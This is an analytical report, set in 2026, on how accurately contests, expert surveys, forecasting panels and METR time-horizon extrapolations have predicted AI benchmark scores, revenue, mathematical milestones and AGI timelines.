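The contests described so far drew mostly on people with no particular commitment to fast AI progress. The website AI Digest recruited a different group, mainly through social media and its newsletter, and asked them to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Of the 421 respondents, half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with the survey's organisers.

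| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
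| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022, although they looked only a year ahead. The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median of later forecasts was about 10% too high, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

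The worst benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked rather than on the trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would withhold high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. Respondents expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach the ceiling, as scores often do once they start to climb, but progress was slower.

Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. The starting figure partly misled them because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many would still have guessed too low with the correct figure, because they wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8 times.

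The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Respondents doubted that AI would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category, which is a risk for any question that relies on a company's own rating system.

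About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges did so, which is very close to the target. On revenue, the figure was only 58%. (Each figure depends on a single outcome, so a different result could have changed it a great deal.)

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was well within chance. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions helped little in choosing between long-term views. This makes sense because two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether high scores bring AI close to doing every job.

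### Panel forecasts overtaken by events

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public with new questions every month. The questions cover general AI, broad scenarios for 2030 and performance on benchmarks. The benchmark questions are easier to score than the others, but several are already out of date.

The first was FrontierMath. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in mid-2026, and by September the best score was 94%.

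The panel was asked to forecast scores on the original version of FrontierMath, but these scores come from a corrected version. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, audited it in 2026, corrected errors in 42% of the problems and found that scores rose as a result (Backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). If many of those errors made the official answer wrong, no AI could have scored 94% on the original version. The panel's forecast may therefore have been a little more accurate for the original test than it looks, but it still greatly underestimated AI's mathematical ability.

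The second case is less clear because it involved only 15 problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% by the end of 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Each problem was worth almost 7 percentage points, however, and a reader noted in the comments that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than those models combined, which is a smaller advance than a jump from 7% to 33% suggests.

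The third forecast began to look out of date before the survey closed. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that METR would report by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

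The same survey suggests that superforecasters are no longer consistently the more cautious group. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters' median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

LEAP also asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. Experts and superforecasters both gave this a chance of about 20% by 2030. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but formal validation could take several years, and the answer for 2027 will probably still be no under the panel's rules. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute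 accepts the solution, which it will not do until at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, noticed this rule and gave 2027 a probability of only 2%.

Mayland will probably get an almost perfect score for that forecast, even if the solution of September 2026 turns out to be correct. The institute might not recognise the solution even by 2030, because the only earlier one it recognised, of the Poincaré conjecture, waited seven years. Some of the caution in the panel's 20% may therefore have been about the institute's procedures rather than AI's mathematical ability.

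### Todd's comparison

Todd's comparison, published in October 2026, drew partly on LEAP. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

Forecasters underestimated revenue and adoption as well as benchmark results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

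In March 2025, Todd published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. Yet his forecasts also mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 40% a year early. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. Of the five panel forecasts he could assess, three were within his stated ranges and two were much too low. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seemed on track, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high.

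Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected scores by adding a fixed amount when he should have multiplied by a fixed factor. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, adding gives 6% and then 8%, while multiplying gives 8% and then 16%. Multiplying works better while scores are low, though it must fail before they reach 100%. He reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

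His verdict on company leaders is rather generous. He suggests that a reader who took "six months" to mean 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well, but 18 months is three times as long as six. The leaders' public remarks also lack the fixed rules of a panel question, so the result depends heavily on which remarks one chooses and how one reads them.

### Whether forecasters are too slow in general

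The forecasts that events have already overtaken are a biased sample, because a forecast for 2030 can be shown in 2026 to be too low, but not too high. For example, the median LEAP expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland thought that regulation and the need to expand city by city would hold the figure to 2.2%, which is about what it would reach by doubling each year. If Mayland is right, the experts' forecast was more than three times too high, but it won't appear on any list of errors yet.

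A fairer test would use every question that has resolved, whichever way the forecasts missed. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, did this for 69 questions with horizons from six months to several years, checking where each result fell within the range of outcomes that the Metaculus crowd had forecast. If a crowd leans neither way, about a tenth of results should fall in each tenth of its ranges. Across all 69 questions, the results were consistent with this pattern, so there was no evidence of a general bias.

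The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors offset each other in the average. It may also have slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, but that difference could be due to chance. When its forecasts were too high, they were often much too high, and the result was more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of the forecast range than anywhere else below the middle.

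Prieto doubts that some of these questions are useful for measuring AI progress. Several relied on a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations rather than AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The tournament is therefore good evidence that people do not underestimate everything connected with AI, but weaker evidence about the past three years.

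The later contests show a similar split, with exceptions on both sides. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern and SWE-bench scores, but revenue, a measure of real use, grew much faster than they expected. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

It is also unclear how many separate errors the contests recorded, because the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models explains most of the benchmark results. A forecaster who misjudged that trend would have been wrong about MATH, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. If the trend slowed in 2027, the same forecaster's predictions could be too high on every question.

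Mathematicians changed how they work soon after AI models scored highly on tests, though the delay may be long in other fields. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians can start using a new model the day it comes out, whereas a driverless taxi company needs vehicles and permits.

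The contests thus give good reason to move a general panel's dates earlier for tests of mathematics or programming. They give less reason to do so for milestones such as a Superhuman AI Researcher. RE-Bench comes closest to measuring that ability, but Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on a codebase of millions of lines. The contests give no reason to expect forecasters' dates to be too late for milestones that depend on regulators, factories or public opinion.

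### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might eventually predict AI progress better than people do. They are now close to the best human forecasters, though how close depends on the contest.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on yes-or-no questions about future events. Half of each system's score comes from questions generated automatically from public data, such as share prices, and half from questions on prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. These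 questions require judgement about unusual events more often than the generated ones do.

The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones since. The institute adjusts the scores for the difficulty of the questions, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

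Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had raised this objection in the spring, along with several others. The superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and did not work in teams, although teamwork is known to improve their accuracy. AI developers now know where the data questions come from and can prepare for them. Some systems also copied market prices. When GPT-4.5 was given the market's forecasts, it submitted exactly the same figure on 26 of 122 questions. These are fair criticisms, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in how they compare with AI. Its strongest evidence is out of date. In April, superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions, against 0.059 for the best AI, but by July that lead had gone.

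Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions at almost the same time. Its latest contest, in early 2026, set ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the AI team's score is

100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability),

so a negative score means that the professionals gave the true outcome a higher probability. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20, which corresponds to giving the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In early 2026, it averaged −1.25, or about 1% less. Metaculus could not rule out that this small remaining gap was due to chance.

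The professionals still took nine of the top ten places when everyone competed separately. But they had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts, while the AI systems had 90 minutes and worked alone.

Many earlier claims that AI had caught up came from testing it on events that had already happened. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) casts doubt on these claims, because a system may have learned the outcome in training or found it in a web search. It also quotes an October 2025 extrapolation by the Forecasting Research Institute, which projected parity on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. If the July result holds up, the projected date was about four months too late, a small error by the standards of this field.

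Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* asks whether AI forecasting will now level off near the skill of the best humans, because there is a limit to how predictable the world is, or go far beyond it. The answer would matter a lot for projections of 2030, but none of these contests tests forecasts that far ahead. The Metaculus questions resolved within months, and most of the ForecastBench questions resolved so far had short deadlines.

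AI forecasters may also pick up the human habit of expecting little change from the way people set them up. Metaculus, for example, tells its own test systems in a standard prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the early 2026 contest resolved to no. On the AI benchmarks of the past five years, the advice would probably have led the systems to make the same mistake as the superforecasters.

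## Expert surveys on when AI will reach general milestones

The scored contests mostly cover test results a year or two away. Nobody has a track record of predicting when AI will match people at everything they do, so researchers have turned to surveys of experts. The answers range from 2028 to the twenty-second century. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from how the question was worded, who was asked and the month they answered.

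### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace writes in *FAQ* that the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. According to AI Impacts, the 2023 round had 2,778 participants from six venues, up from about 700 from two venues the year before.

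The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible if science continues "without major negative disruption", so the result is a conditional forecast. Some respondents give a probability for each of several listed years, while others give a year for each of several listed probabilities. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and combines the curves into one. The headline date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%, even if few respondents put the probability at 50% for that year. For example, if three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 50% and 5%, the average is 50%, although only one of them gave that figure.

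That date was 2061 in the first round and 2060 in the second. Even this small change meant that researchers expected faster progress, because time alone would have moved the median later. In October 2023, fourteen months after the second round, the date moved to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between. The sample had also changed, so some of the 13-year shift may come from surveying different people.

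AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers, and published the results in September 2026. During those 21 months, the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from at most about 24% to 94%. A recently published survey can thus describe what experts believed several generations of AI models ago.

### Tasks and occupations

The 2023 respondents gave HLMI about a 25% chance by the early 2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Yet their median probability that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5%. These figures conflict, because machines that do every task better than people can also do an AI researcher's job. The conflict complicates comparison with the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) likely in 2027. Depending on the question, the 2023 respondents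 thought something like an SAR was either fairly plausible within a decade or very unlikely.

The same problem affects the survey's main result. AI Impacts asked one group of respondents when HLMI would arrive and another when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation, a gap of 69 years. In the 2022 round, the dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. The answers differ this much even though the two questions seem to describe nearly the same machine, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

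Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only people who got the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Those who got the other question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some people may also have thought about when employers would replace their workers, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

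The list of jobs seems the most interesting of these. In Tetlock's exercise on the break-up of Canada, experts raised their probabilities when they considered the separate ways it could happen. Considering separate cases may have had the opposite effect here, because full automation requires every occupation to be automated, while any one of several paths could break up Canada. People who picture a surgeon, a plumber and a judge have specific reasons to choose a later date, but people who read "every task" may not think of any particular difficulty.

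It is unclear whether 2116 is the better answer. The respondents who thought about jobs may have remembered real obstacles that the others forgot, or they may have given too much weight to whichever job seemed hardest. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski recommends pooling the answers to both questions. This changes the result a great deal, and he is only moderately confident that it is an improvement. He is much surer that any summary should show how widely the answers vary. Pooling stops writers from quoting whichever date suits their argument, but the pooled date still depends on how many people received each question.

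Wording can matter even more when probabilities are tiny. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people about the risk of human extinction by 2100, the median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Most people have little practice distinguishing very small probabilities, so the effect should be weaker for questions whose answers lie between, say, 20% and 80%.

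### General AI according to LEAP

LEAP asked its members a more exact question in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much as the human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this agreement if it happened.

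The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065.

These years apply only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance, one has to multiply by 80%:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
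|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

So the typical expert does not think AGI as likely as not by 2050. On a straight line between the last two rows, the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. (The figures are approximate, because the product of two medians is not exactly the view of any one expert.)

What AGI means here is also somewhat unclear. A footnote to the institute's article describes it as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile. The questionnaire seems to have used the longer definition, but a reader who saw only the footnote would take 2050 as the date of a considerably stronger system.

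Superforecasters now seem to expect general AI sooner than they did in 2022. In that year's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), they forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their median probabilities as 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. The LEAP figures imply about 40% by 2047. Much of the probability has moved from the second half of the century to the first, while the probability for the whole century has hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different tests, Bostrom's judgment and a panel vote, and different people took part.

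LEAP can avoid the problem of changing samples by asking the same people twice. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, its participants forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expert's expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of these participants changed their forecasts by no more than one level, despite nine months of rapid progress in AI.

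### Sentinel's revision

Other forecasters have changed their dates much faster. According to Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 in November 2026. That cut the expected wait by more than half.

| Who answered | When | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
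| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

Differences in definition explain some of the gap between Sentinel and the AI Impacts survey, because HLMI includes physical work and so needs robots, but they explain little of the gap between Sentinel and LEAP. LEAP's AGI needs no robots and only has to beat nine out of ten professionals, while "superhuman" suggests a system better than the best of them. Based on these definitions alone, Sentinel's date should be later than LEAP's. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and affordable, and that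 most of the panel agree it qualifies. These requirements might delay LEAP's date by a few years, but hardly by twenty.

Most of the difference must therefore come from the forecasters and what they knew when they answered. The panel finished in May, before METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people shortening their timelines in response to that estimate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Lifland and colleagues based their revision on the same estimate. If it is wrong, several of the new dates would be wrong together, so they are not independent evidence.

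The people in these groups also started with different beliefs. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists about the field. This selection is probably stronger in groups that form around AI risk. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that 90% of respondents to the AI Digest survey expected HLMI by 2040, seven years before the date by which AI Impacts respondents gave it even odds.

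### Turning three scenarios into a percentage

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies in between. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

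The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. The Forecasting Research Institute first published the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. It corrected its report after readers objected, including a critic who writes as titotal. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the new wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. By then the first version had spread, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it on a widely read technology blog as "only a 23% chance".

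A predicted share of votes is a different quantity from a probability, as it is in an election. A candidate who is expected to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. The three panelists in this invented example all expect the rapid scenario to get about 23% of the votes on average, but they disagree completely about whether it will come first:

| What the panelist believes about the vote in 2030 | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" comes first |
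|---|---|---|
| The panel will certainly split 23% rapid, 49% moderate, 28% slow | 23% | 0% |
| There is a 23% chance that everyone picks rapid, and otherwise nobody does | 0.23 × 100% = 23% | 23% |
| There is a 60% chance that 38% pick rapid and 31% pick each of the others, and otherwise nobody picks rapid | 0.60 × 38% ≈ 23% | 60% |

With three options, a scenario can win with just over a third of the votes, so an expected share of 23% is compatible with any chance of winning from zero to almost 70%. The answers are also hard to interpret because the question did not specify whether to give the average share or the most likely one. The second panelist in the table, who thinks the most likely result is that nobody picks "rapid", could reasonably have answered 0%.

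One of the report's authors, not speaking officially for the institute, agreed that the "best matching" qualifier should have been included but defended the question. No statistic will show in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", so the panel's verdict is a way to settle the question and reward accuracy. The author maintained that the results can still be expressed as the probability that reality best matches a scenario. The question is only one of many in LEAP, most of which have outcomes that anyone can look up.

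The defence is partly right. If panelists report the average share they expect, 23% is the probability that a panelist drawn at random in 2030 will choose the rapid scenario. But a government preparing for rapid progress wants to know how likely that progress is, and one random panelist could disagree with the majority. The institute could have asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would choose "rapid". The panel's verdict would also have settled that question, and LEAP used this form for AGI in 2026.

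Critics also complained that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that panelists had no option for a world with less. The author replied that "best matching" covers such a world, since anyone who expected less progress would still choose "slow", and added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The choice of scenarios still matters, because a fourth in which AI stalled would have drawn some votes and changed the meaning of the 28% for "slow".

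### A mathematical milestone 28 years early

One part of the slow scenario is already out of date. In 2026, AI began to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, including two Millennium Prize Problems. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers.

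Few experts had expected this so soon. Todd reports that in the AI Impacts round of December 2024, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem of this kind was about 2054. LEAP's experts came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives their median forecast in 2025 as a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most confident quarter gave 81% or more and the least confident quarter 30% or less. If the question resolves to yes, a forecast of 60% will get a Brier score of 0.16, one of 81% will get 0.04 and one of 30% will get 0.49.

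In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the advance. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Todd, who had also put the chance far too low, had assumed a large gap between difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

A median forecast of 2054 is compatible with a solution in 2026. If the yearly chance of a solution were constant and the cumulative chance reached 50% after 30 years, the chance of a solution within the first 21 months would be 4%. Forecasters who give 4% to each of 25 events should expect one of them to happen. This milestone draws attention because it came early, as do the benchmarks that were reached sooner than forecast.

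How far the miss should change one's view of the other dates depends on what caused it. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance that the survey's dates are about right, a 25% chance that they are too late only for mathematics, and a 25% chance that they are too late for everything. Suppose also that a solution by September 2026 had a 4% chance in the first case and a 30% chance in the other two. After the solution, the probabilities are:

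- dates about right: 0.50 × 0.04 / 0.17 = 12%
- too late only for mathematics: 0.25 × 0.30 / 0.17 = 44%
- too late for everything: 0.25 × 0.30 / 0.17 = 44%

(The 0.17 is the sum of the three products.) The reader should lose most of their trust in the mathematical dates and become more suspicious of the rest. The solution doesn't help decide between the last two explanations, because it was equally likely under both. Deciding between them requires milestones outside mathematics.

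The AI Impacts surveys have a mixed record of predicting milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked milestones from the 2016 survey and found that researchers had placed six too early and six too late, mostly by small margins. 80,000 Hours considers the estimates too pessimistic about AI overall. For example, respondents in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. These assessments can both be right, because many of the 2016 milestones came due before language models improved so quickly, and the later errors mostly concern tasks those models are good at.

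The forecasts got the order of the milestones wrong, as well as their dates. The 2054 date for solving a famous open problem was seven years later than the previous round's 2047 date for HLMI. Researchers apparently thought such a problem would be among the last things AI managed, perhaps even after it could do every ordinary job. If that order had held, AI would now be able to replace plumbers and surgeons. It can't, so the Riemann proof doesn't show that AI can already do human work that looks easier, or that it soon will. A proof can be checked by computer and requires no physical work, which is also true of much programming and some AI research, but of very little nursing. The proof is therefore a better reason to move up the date for an Automated Coder than the date for HLMI.

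## Extrapolated trends and quantitative models

Modellers take a measure that has risen steadily, decide what level it must reach for a milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach that level, rather than asking people for a date as in a survey. Critics can then change one assumption and see how far the calculated date moves. But the method has not produced stable dates. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025 and has moved them earlier three times since.

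### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks. It then runs each AI model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

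*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the horizons METR reported for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Together they imply a k of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about half a minute. So a company that wants to leave an AI unsupervised should look at a much shorter horizon than the 50% figure in the headlines.

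METR estimates a doubling time by plotting the time horizons of the best models against their release dates and fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the long-run figure stayed at about 196 days, or six and a half months. For models released since 2023, the doubling time on the older tasks had been 165 days.

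Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models, such as GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

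### From three hours to a working year

Suppose an Automated Coder must succeed 80% of the time on projects that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours. In May 2026, METR put the best 80% horizon at 3.1 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would take log₂(2,000 / 3.1) = 9.3 doublings, which is 37 months at four months per doubling or 65 months at seven. The table repeats the calculation for other requirements.

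| Required horizon at 80% success | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | December 2029 | September 2032 |
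| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 14.7 | March 2031 | November 2034 |

If the doubling time is four months, tripling the requirement from one year to three delays the date by only six months, because it adds fewer than two doublings. Lengthening the doubling time to seven months delays the one-year date by 28 months. But nobody knows the requirement even to within a factor of three. It could be anywhere from a week to a career, a 2,000-fold range that spans 44 months at the four-month doubling time.

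In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. He also cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Starting from a horizon of 3.1 hours, the two changes would bring the date forward by about 23 months, 16 of them from the shorter doubling time.

It therefore matters whether the faster pace will last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The effect may fade if that was a single improvement, but four months is the better guide if companies keep finding improvements of that size. All of these dates also assume a smooth trend, without the accumulating shocks that Farmer and Lafond found in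 the costs of other technologies.

### What a longer horizon means

Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons may have grown quickly in the past partly because AIs were crossing this easier range, and nobody yet knows whether there is another between a week and a year.

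The measurements have also become much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. METR had few tasks of that length, and had often estimated how long a person would need for them rather than timing anyone. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, uncertainty about the starting point alone amounts to more than a year. Even with this uncertainty, Cotra's January forecast was too low. It expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, which is roughly METR's November figure.

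The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. If the second gap stayed constant, it would delay a forecast date by four to six months at the faster pace.

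In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a far larger gap. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 33 corresponds to a delay of about 20 months. Naam compares the companies' figures with horizons inferred from general benchmark scores, not with METR's direct measurements, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. But Naam also reports that the gap is widening. If so, the horizon on real work is doubling more slowly than METR's, and the delay will grow with every doubling still required.

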